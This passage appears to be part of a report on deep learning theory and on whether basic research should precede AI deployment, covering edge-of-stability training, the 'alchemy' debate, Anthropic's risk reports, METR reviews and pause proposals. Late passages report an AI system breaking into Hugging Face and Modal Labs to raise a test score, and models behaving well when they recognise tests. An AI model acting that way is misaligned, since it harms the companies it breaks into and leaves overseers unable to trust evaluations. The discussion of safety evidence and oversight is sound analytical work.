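If k is less than 2/η, the multiplier is between −1 and 1, and x gets closer to the bottom with each step. If k is greater than 2/η, x jumps from one side of the bottom to the other and gets farther from it each time. With η = 0.01, the limit is 200. At a curvature of 150, the multiplier is −0.5, so the distance from the bottom halves with each step. At 250, the multiplier is −1.5, and the distance grows by half. The weight v in the report's first example had a curvature of 2 and a step size of 0.1, far below its limit of 20, so it approached −2 smoothly.

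According to classical theory, developers should therefore keep the sharpness below 2/η. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) used all the training examples for every step and found that the sharpness usually rose to about 2/η and then stayed there. With η = 0.01, it climbed to 200, the weights began to swing back and forth, and the loss jumped about 215 steps later. The loss then went on falling, though unevenly.

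Researchers can use this to predict sharpness without knowing what the network is learning. If they reduce the step size from 2/200 to 2/300, the sharpness should rise from about 200 to about 300 and stop. When Cohen and colleagues made this change in the middle of training, the sharpness did so. Later mathematical work showed that training recovers because the swings push the weights toward flatter parts of the landscape, which lowers the sharpness until the swings die down. Nobody has adequately explained why sharpness rises in the first place in realistic networks.

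*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) averages out the swings in the weights and accurately predicts their path over long stretches of training. The calculation takes so much computing power that researchers can do it only for small networks, and it becomes less accurate at large step sizes.

Recent experiments have clarified when the law applies. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compared ten training methods on CIFAR-10. Once the researchers adjusted for each method's effective step size, the runs followed almost the same path before reaching the edge. At small enough step sizes, the sharpness never rose above its starting value.

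Developers train language models on a small batch of examples at each step, which adds noise. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied models of up to 787 million parameters. They replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation, a bowl shape with the same local slope and curvature, and tested which step sizes made training on it unstable. In one case, the approximation was stable at the actual step size but not at 1.2 times that size, so training was close to the edge of stability. Training was often close to the edge, but not when the step size or the batch was small enough.

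In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 150 million parameters and reached a somewhat different conclusion. They varied the batch size as well as the step size, and found that training with small batches is also at an edge, but one that noise creates. They think most language-model training is at one of these two edges. They also tested how long a quadratic approximation could predict the real loss. Starting 90% of the way through training, it stayed accurate for 8% to 10% of the whole run, but starting at 10%, it stayed accurate for no more than 0.3%. Simple theory therefore describes the end of training much better than the beginning, when the network changes fastest.

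So far, the law also does little to explain the original puzzle of how well networks handle new data. Cohen and colleagues did not claim that sharpness determines this, and Simon and colleagues still list the connection as an open problem.

### Objections to a theory of deep learning

One reason for doubt is that capable people have looked for such a theory for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that the most informative systems are recent, that many more researchers now study them, and that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop. These are fair reasons to keep looking, but they aren't evidence that a theory is near.

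A more specific objection is that mathematicians understand only toy networks, which are nothing like a large language model. Simon and colleagues accept that a theory of a whole language model is a long way off, but answer that theories of separate parts are already useful. The rule for step sizes supports their answer, since it came from studying infinite networks and works on real ones. Other critics think researchers need a theory of data rather than of networks. Simon and colleagues want both, and Cagnetta and colleagues' result shows why, because their exponent depends both on the statistics of text and on how quickly a network learns to use them.

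Some people expect AI systems to work out the theory before humans do. Simon and colleagues think people and AI are more likely to make the main advances together. They also argue that people will need a theory they can understand to oversee AI, even if an AI system discovers it. This argument is more secure than their forecast.

Simon and colleagues are optimistic because they see the obstacle as complexity rather than opacity, which is also how some theorists see Burrell's third kind of opacity. Biologists have to infer a cell's rules from observations, whereas deep learning researchers already know the rules of training and can repeat any experiment. They can therefore concentrate on finding overall quantities that behave simply despite the complexity.

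### The case for studying training

In a position paper for a major machine-learning conference, Biderman and colleagues argue that developers too often train a model, discover a fault and patch it. For example, when OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly pictures of white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the bias in the model remained. Biderman and colleagues want researchers to ask why the model developed the bias.

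They also warn that studying only finished models can mislead. Some neurons in image networks respond to a single category, so studying them seemed like a good way to understand the networks. Later experiments found that these neurons harmed performance and were left over from an early stage of training.

Biderman and colleagues measure progress by three increasingly difficult abilities: predicting a property of a model from its training setup, correcting the model during training, and designing training to produce a chosen property. Scaling laws can predict loss and performance on some benchmarks, but researchers mostly cannot even predict social bias. For example, a developer might want an image generator to show women in each profession in proportion to their actual share of its workforce. Matching those proportions in the training images is not enough, and nobody knows which proportions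 would produce the desired result.

Research on memorized text has been more successful. One group predicted that models would be more likely to memorize text they saw late in training. In its first experiments, the group found no effect of training order, but later researchers with better methods confirmed the prediction.

Many engineers think experiments, benchmarks and repairs are enough, since systems keep improving. Biderman and colleagues agree that this approach has worked, but argue that it gives little warning of failures and that repairs often don't carry over to new situations. They don't test this argument, and they acknowledge that someone could fit curves to predict or even design a property without understanding it. The scaling formula, for example, was only a fitted curve until researchers began to derive its exponents.

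### What the theory can predict about one model

Current theory can tell developers a good deal about a model as a whole, but very little about its individual answers:

| Question about one model | What researchers can predict |
|---|---|
| What will its average loss be? | A good estimate, from smaller models of the same kind |
| Which step size will train it well? | A good estimate, from smaller models |
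| How sharp will its loss surface become? | Often about 2/η, with exceptions for small steps and small batches |
| What will it be able to do? | Scores on some benchmarks |
| Which passages will it memorize? | General tendencies, but not the particular passages |
| Why did it give this answer? | Nothing specific |

Average loss is a poor measure of rare behavior because it combines so many predictions. Suppose a model suddenly learns a skill that matters for one token in 10,000, and its loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 1. The average falls by only 0.0004, which nobody would notice. Biderman and colleagues cite research that found abrupt gains in particular skills while the overall loss curve stayed smooth.

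A network can also lower its loss by learning a shortcut, such as recognizing which hospital a chest X-ray came from. If real networks learn strong patterns first, as deep linear networks do, they will often learn such a shortcut early, because the hospital may be easier to detect than the disease. The theory therefore gives developers a general reason to expect shortcuts, but they cannot use it to identify which ones a particular network uses.

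For some behaviors, even a much better theory might predict only probabilities. Networks that differ only in their random starting weights can perform equally well on ordinary tests and still respond differently to unusual inputs. So a bank that wants to know how its own network handles unusual applicants has to test or examine that network.

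## Should basic research come before deployment?

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google told a leading machine-learning conference that the field had become alchemy. He and Ben Recht were accepting an award for a paper they had written ten years earlier. Rahimi said that researchers had collected tricks that worked well but nobody understood. He granted that alchemists had made useful discoveries, and he thought alchemy was good enough for photo-sharing services. But he noted that people were now using the same methods to build systems for health care and public debate.

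Others recognized the description. *Has artificial intelligence become alchemy?* (Hutson, 2018) quotes François Chollet, also of Google, on "cargo-cult practices", habits that researchers copy without knowing whether they help.

One of Rahimi's examples was a training run that broke after someone changed how a program rounded numbers. A colleague later found the cause, as he and Recht explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017). The training method, called Adam, keeps a running average v of the squared slope g of the loss for each weight, and uses it to set the size of the next step:

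v ← β₂ · v + (1 − β₂) · g²

Engineers had set β₂ to 0.999, and the new rounding turned it into exactly 1. The average then stayed at its starting value of zero, and the program divided by zero. Rahimi and Recht accepted that this was a software bug and not a flaw in the method, but they stood by a second example, in which adding the same numbers in a different order led training to very different solutions.

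In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He agreed that understanding is good but argued that useful inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, citing the telescope, the steam engine, the airplane and the computer as examples. In his view, theorists prefer simple problems and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance.

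### Steam engines and aircraft

The dates support LeCun. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, but Sadi Carnot did not publish the work that began thermodynamics until 1824. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, before anyone had a usable theory of lift for real wings.

However, these inventors went beyond trial and error by running controlled experiments on simple parts, though they had no complete theory. James Watt measured how much steam a model Newcomen engine used, found that most of it went into reheating the cylinder after every stroke, and designed a separate condenser to avoid the waste. The Wrights' 1901 glider produced far less lift than they had calculated from published tables, so they built a wind tunnel and measured about 200 small wing shapes.

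Rahimi was asking for much the same thing. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, he wrote that mathematics for its own sake would not help and he wanted "simple experiments, simple theorems" that newcomers could learn from. He and Recht also said they were not asking the field to slow down. So the two sides disagreed less about research than about whether it was fair to call work done without such research "alchemy".

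People also used engines and aircraft before they understood them, with deadly results. Exploding boilers killed thousands of steamboat passengers and crew in the United States. In the 1830s the federal government paid for experiments on why boilers burst, and in 1852 Congress required inspections and pressure tests. In 1954 two Comet jetliners broke up in the air because repeated pressurization had cracked the metal of their cabins. The manufacturer had put a test cabin through many more pressure cycles than either plane had flown. But engineers had earlier pumped the same cabin to an unusually high pressure, which happened to strengthen the metal at its weak points. If they had understood metal fatigue better, they would have known that the test was misleading.

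The history therefore supports building first when failures are local and engineers can learn from each one. Neural networks only partly meet these conditions. Boilers burst one at a time, but millions of people may use copies of the same network, and every copy has the same fault. However, a company can withdraw a network from its own servers in minutes, although this doesn't remove copies that others hold if it has already published the weights.

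LeCun's best historical evidence is that researchers in his own field largely abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, partly because nobody could guarantee that training would find good weights. They turned to methods with proofs. LeCun compares this to looking for lost keys under a street light because the light is better there. A rule that theory must come first would have held back the network that won the 2012 vision contest, and probably the program in the Swedish mammography trial.

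*Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares deep learning instead to cryptography before Claude Shannon and the invention of public-key methods. People trusted old ciphers because nobody was known to have broken them, but this was poor evidence that the ciphers would withstand a clever new attacker. Unlike steam engines, language models have users who try to trick them, and some models can detect when they are being tested. A lack of known failures may therefore be as misleading for a model as it was for a cipher.

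### The argument and its unstated premise

People who want research to come before deployment rarely set out their argument in full. It can be put like this:

1. Nobody can tell from the inside of a large network how it will act in conditions that nobody has tried.
2. Tests cover only the conditions that people tried and others like them.
3. When a system is very capable or very widely used, some failures would be extremely costly or irreversible.
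4. Research can provide enough understanding to prevent many of these failures, and soon enough to be worth the wait.
5. So developers should not deploy such systems until they have that understanding.

The first premise fairly describes the field as of December 2026, since researchers can fully trace only some answers and theory predicts average loss much better than particular behavior. The second follows because tests cover only the inputs that testers think to include. The Swiss research magazine Horizons described two unexpected failures from the late 2010s. Pascal Frossard's group at EPFL in Lausanne made a barely visible change to a picture of a sock, and a network classified it as an elephant. Anh Nguyen of Auburn University found that adding legs to a picture of a zebra, which few testers would have thought to try, tended to increase a network's confidence that it was a zebra.

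In 2017, the idea that AI systems could cause irreversible harm was largely speculation. By the summer of 2026, they had at least caused harm that nobody had instructed them to cause. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), an AI system broke into two technology companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to raise its score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused its own model training in response. The damage was reversible, but a stronger system might have done more.

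The argument depends heavily on the fourth premise, which usually goes unstated. Someone can accept the first three and still think that the research would take too long, fail to give the needed assurance, or come too late because other developers did not wait.

### What current assurance depends on

Developers deploy systems they don't fully understand, so they need some other reason to think them safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the most detailed attempts to give such reasons. It concerns misalignment, in which a model has aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to be severely misaligned across all situations without anyone knowing. It based the second claim on its experience with earlier models, on experiments with training designed to produce bad behavior, and on how it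 trained and assessed the current models. Anthropic acknowledged, among other limitations, that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models might recognize tests more often than it believed.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed.

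A simple formula shows why the reason for the low risk matters. Suppose

risk = m × c × s

where m is the chance that a model has harmful aims, c is the chance that a model with such aims could carry them out if nothing stopped it, and s is the chance that safeguards would fail to stop it. If nobody can say anything about m or s except that they are at most 1, the risk can still be no higher than c. With an invented c of 0.001, it is at most one in a thousand. If later models raise c to 0.3, the same reasoning allows a risk of up to 30%. To get back to one in a thousand, developers would need evidence that m × s is below about 0.003. They could get this from better safeguards, but evidence about m requires some way to find out what a model's aims are.

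METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, partly because the models had limited capabilities. That reason is getting weaker. In November 2026, METR examined whether Anthropic's models could automate AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

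The October review was fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR saw much more for its November work, but outsiders are less able to check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

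In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks the difficulty isn't limited to any one company. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so outside auditors have no agreed standard to audit against. A good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that training taught the model to do well on the benchmark.

### Four different demands

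Some people who accept a version of the argument ask for more research, while others ask for evidence before high-stakes use, a slower pace, or a halt.

Rahimi and Recht wanted researchers to put more effort into explaining their methods, without inventing any less. DARPA's 2016 explainable AI program had the same general aim. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan proposed another DARPA-led program, on interpretability and control, because poor understanding makes it hard to use AI where lives are at stake.

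Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a more urgent case in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He thought very powerful systems might be only a year or two away, and found it unacceptable for people to know nothing about how they worked. He set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, which is now less than a month away. Its tools have found several real faults before release, but METR's verdict and the way the tools' output changes from one layer to the next suggest that the company has not reached the goal. Amodei wanted other companies to invest more in interpretability, governments to require some openness about safety practices, and limits on chip exports to give democratic countries more time, but he did not ask anyone to stop in the meantime.

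**Requiring evidence for high-stakes uses.** Rudin wants courts and hospitals to use readable models when these are accurate enough. For the most capable general models, which nobody knows how to make readable, recent proposals would require evidence of safety instead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A company could meet these requirements without understanding its network if its testing and safeguards were convincing enough. But Cotra's point applies here too, because regulators can't judge the evidence well until someone has worked out how to measure the risk.

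In July 2026 employees of several AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted governments to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for setting the pace of automated AI development, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. They were asking for the ability to slow down, which does not yet exist internationally. Leo Gao, who had defended the goal of fully understanding networks, went further and called for coordination to slow down, comparing what was coming to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Sam Altman said that OpenAI might have to pace development so that society could prepare. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that makes forecasts about AI, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

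The best-known demand for a halt was an open letter organized by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023. Its signers called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, because not even the creators of such systems could "understand, predict, or reliably control" them. They wanted developers to work instead on goals such as making existing systems safer and more interpretable. The leading laboratories did not agree to a pause, and more powerful models soon followed.

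Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have proposed a longer halt. Under their proposed international agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training and ban dangerous research until development could continue safely. People could keep using current, safe applications. Like the 2023 letter, the proposal would mostly restrict the development of stronger systems rather than the deployment of existing ones.

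### The six-week delay

Companies began to slow down in 2026, but only briefly. In September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that companies needed to replace ad hoc decisions with predictable limits that outsiders could verify.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months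 apart.

In the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the delay (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining is delayed.

The forecasters expect more from a waiting period, in which a company may not use a new model to improve later ones until some time has passed. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days as a legal requirement, and Anthropic will try 14 days as an experiment:

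| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of wide ranges, and they assume that the rule applies for the whole period in which AI speeds up its own development. For the longer wait, Lifland also assumes a start in January 2027 and counts every small improvement as a new model. The AI Futures Project wants a much longer slowdown, which is a reason not to treat its model as neutral. But the comparison makes sense, because a company that delays one training run can keep learning how to build the next model, while a waiting period applies again to each new model.

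The estimate measures how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. Anthropic gave a different purpose for its delay. Six weeks may be enough to fix some known security weaknesses, but it is very little time for basic research. The Google DeepMind team, for example, worked on sparse autoencoders for much longer before deciding that the method was not good enough.

### Can the understanding come first?

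LeCun's history suggests that people may have to build a technology before they can understand it. Many behaviors of neural networks appear only in large models. For instance, no language model released before 2024 showed gains from meaningless filler text, so research on earlier models could not have revealed them. Anthropic has warned of sudden changes with scale, so the same problem could arise with future models. This is an objection to the fourth premise, because if it is right, the necessary research can't be done in advance.

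This is a good argument against delaying all construction until a theory is ready, but it doesn't rule out studying a large model before releasing it, as Anthropic did when it traced the unwanted Russian replies in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. Some faults appear only in use, so developers would still need to release a model gradually and watch for problems. They would also have to contain the model while studying it, since the break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test.

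Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Laura Hiscott doubt that the research will succeed even when researchers have the finished model to study. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argued that years of work had produced little insight into how AI systems behave, and that a very large network may be too complex to reduce to an explanation a person can understand. They recommended working from the top down, starting with broad patterns in a network's activations instead of neurons and circuits.

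The evidence since then is mixed. Cammarata's work suggests that individual neurons are more readable than Hendrycks and Hiscott would have expected, but a large model may need hundreds of thousands of them for a single token. The pattern that Anthropic used to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware of being tested is the kind of broad description Hendrycks and Hiscott favor. Their objection is therefore a reason not to delay deployment until the circuits are fully explained, but it doesn't rule out waiting for a higher-level understanding, which might come sooner.

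In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda argued that interpretability could help catch a deceptive model, but that neither it nor any other single method could establish with high confidence that a model was not deceptive. An explanation always leaves something out, and the fault may be in the part left out. He recommended using interpretability as one of several layers of defense.

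Adding safety checks helps only if they fail for different reasons. If three checks each miss a fifth of faults, and their misses are unrelated, only 0.8% of faults (0.2³) will escape all three. But if a tenth of faults can't be detected by any of the checks, perhaps because the model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, at least 10% will escape, and adding more checks of the same kind won't help. Basic research could help even if it never proved that a model was safe, because people need to know why each check works to judge whether the checks would fail together.

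### Would waiting help?

Research on how networks work can also make them more powerful. Rahimi and Recht argued that clearer explanations would make researchers more productive. For example, the step-size rule that came out of the theory of very wide networks makes large models cheaper to train. If such research speeds up the development of dangerous systems more than it makes them safer, doing more of it could increase the risk.

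How serious this objection is depends on the research. A theory of training is useful to anyone who trains models. A method for finding hidden motives mainly helps auditors, though a developer could also use it to fix faults that were holding a model back. The objection is weaker if governments also limit the pace of development, because discoveries could then do less to speed up work on the most powerful systems. It is therefore strongest against the mildest proposal, which is to fund research and change nothing else.

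Each year of delay also postpones the benefits of AI, which Amodei expects to include great advances in medicine, science and the reduction of poverty. Judging by the Swedish mammography trial, a region that waited for a theory of neural networks before using the program would have found fewer cancers at screening.

One way to compare the two sides is to say that a delay is worthwhile if

d × H > B × T

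Here d is the amount by which the delay reduces the chance of a disaster, H is the harm the disaster would do, B is the benefit per year of having the system, and T is the length of the delay in years. Suppose B is 1 and the delay is two years. If a disaster would destroy 1,000 years' worth of benefits, the delay only has to lower its chance by 0.2 percentage points to be worthwhile. If it would destroy four years' worth, the required reduction is 50 points. The potential harm from a narrow medical program that doctors supervise is usually closer to the second case, so trials are a better use of time than waiting for a theory.

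For the most powerful systems, H may be enormous, but d may be close to zero, because a delay lowers the risk only if people use the time to learn something or put better protections in place. And if one company stops while the others continue, the disaster may come from another company's model. For this reason, according to a report summarized by Fudan University, a pause by a single laboratory would accomplish much less than one by laboratories in several countries that could verify that the others had stopped.

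Anthropic has similarly suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modeled on treaties about nuclear missiles, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think the call was genuine. Skeptics can also point to the third version of Anthropic's safety policy, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, notes dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

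Amodei still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that it can be built safely. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it.

Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long the necessary research will take. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States could slow down alone for about that long before losing its lead. If researchers could learn to build very powerful AI safely within that time, a domestic slowdown might be enough. Lifland expects it to take many years, and therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international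 slowdown with China. If the negotiations failed, Lifland would want American companies to continue as slowly as they could without falling behind.
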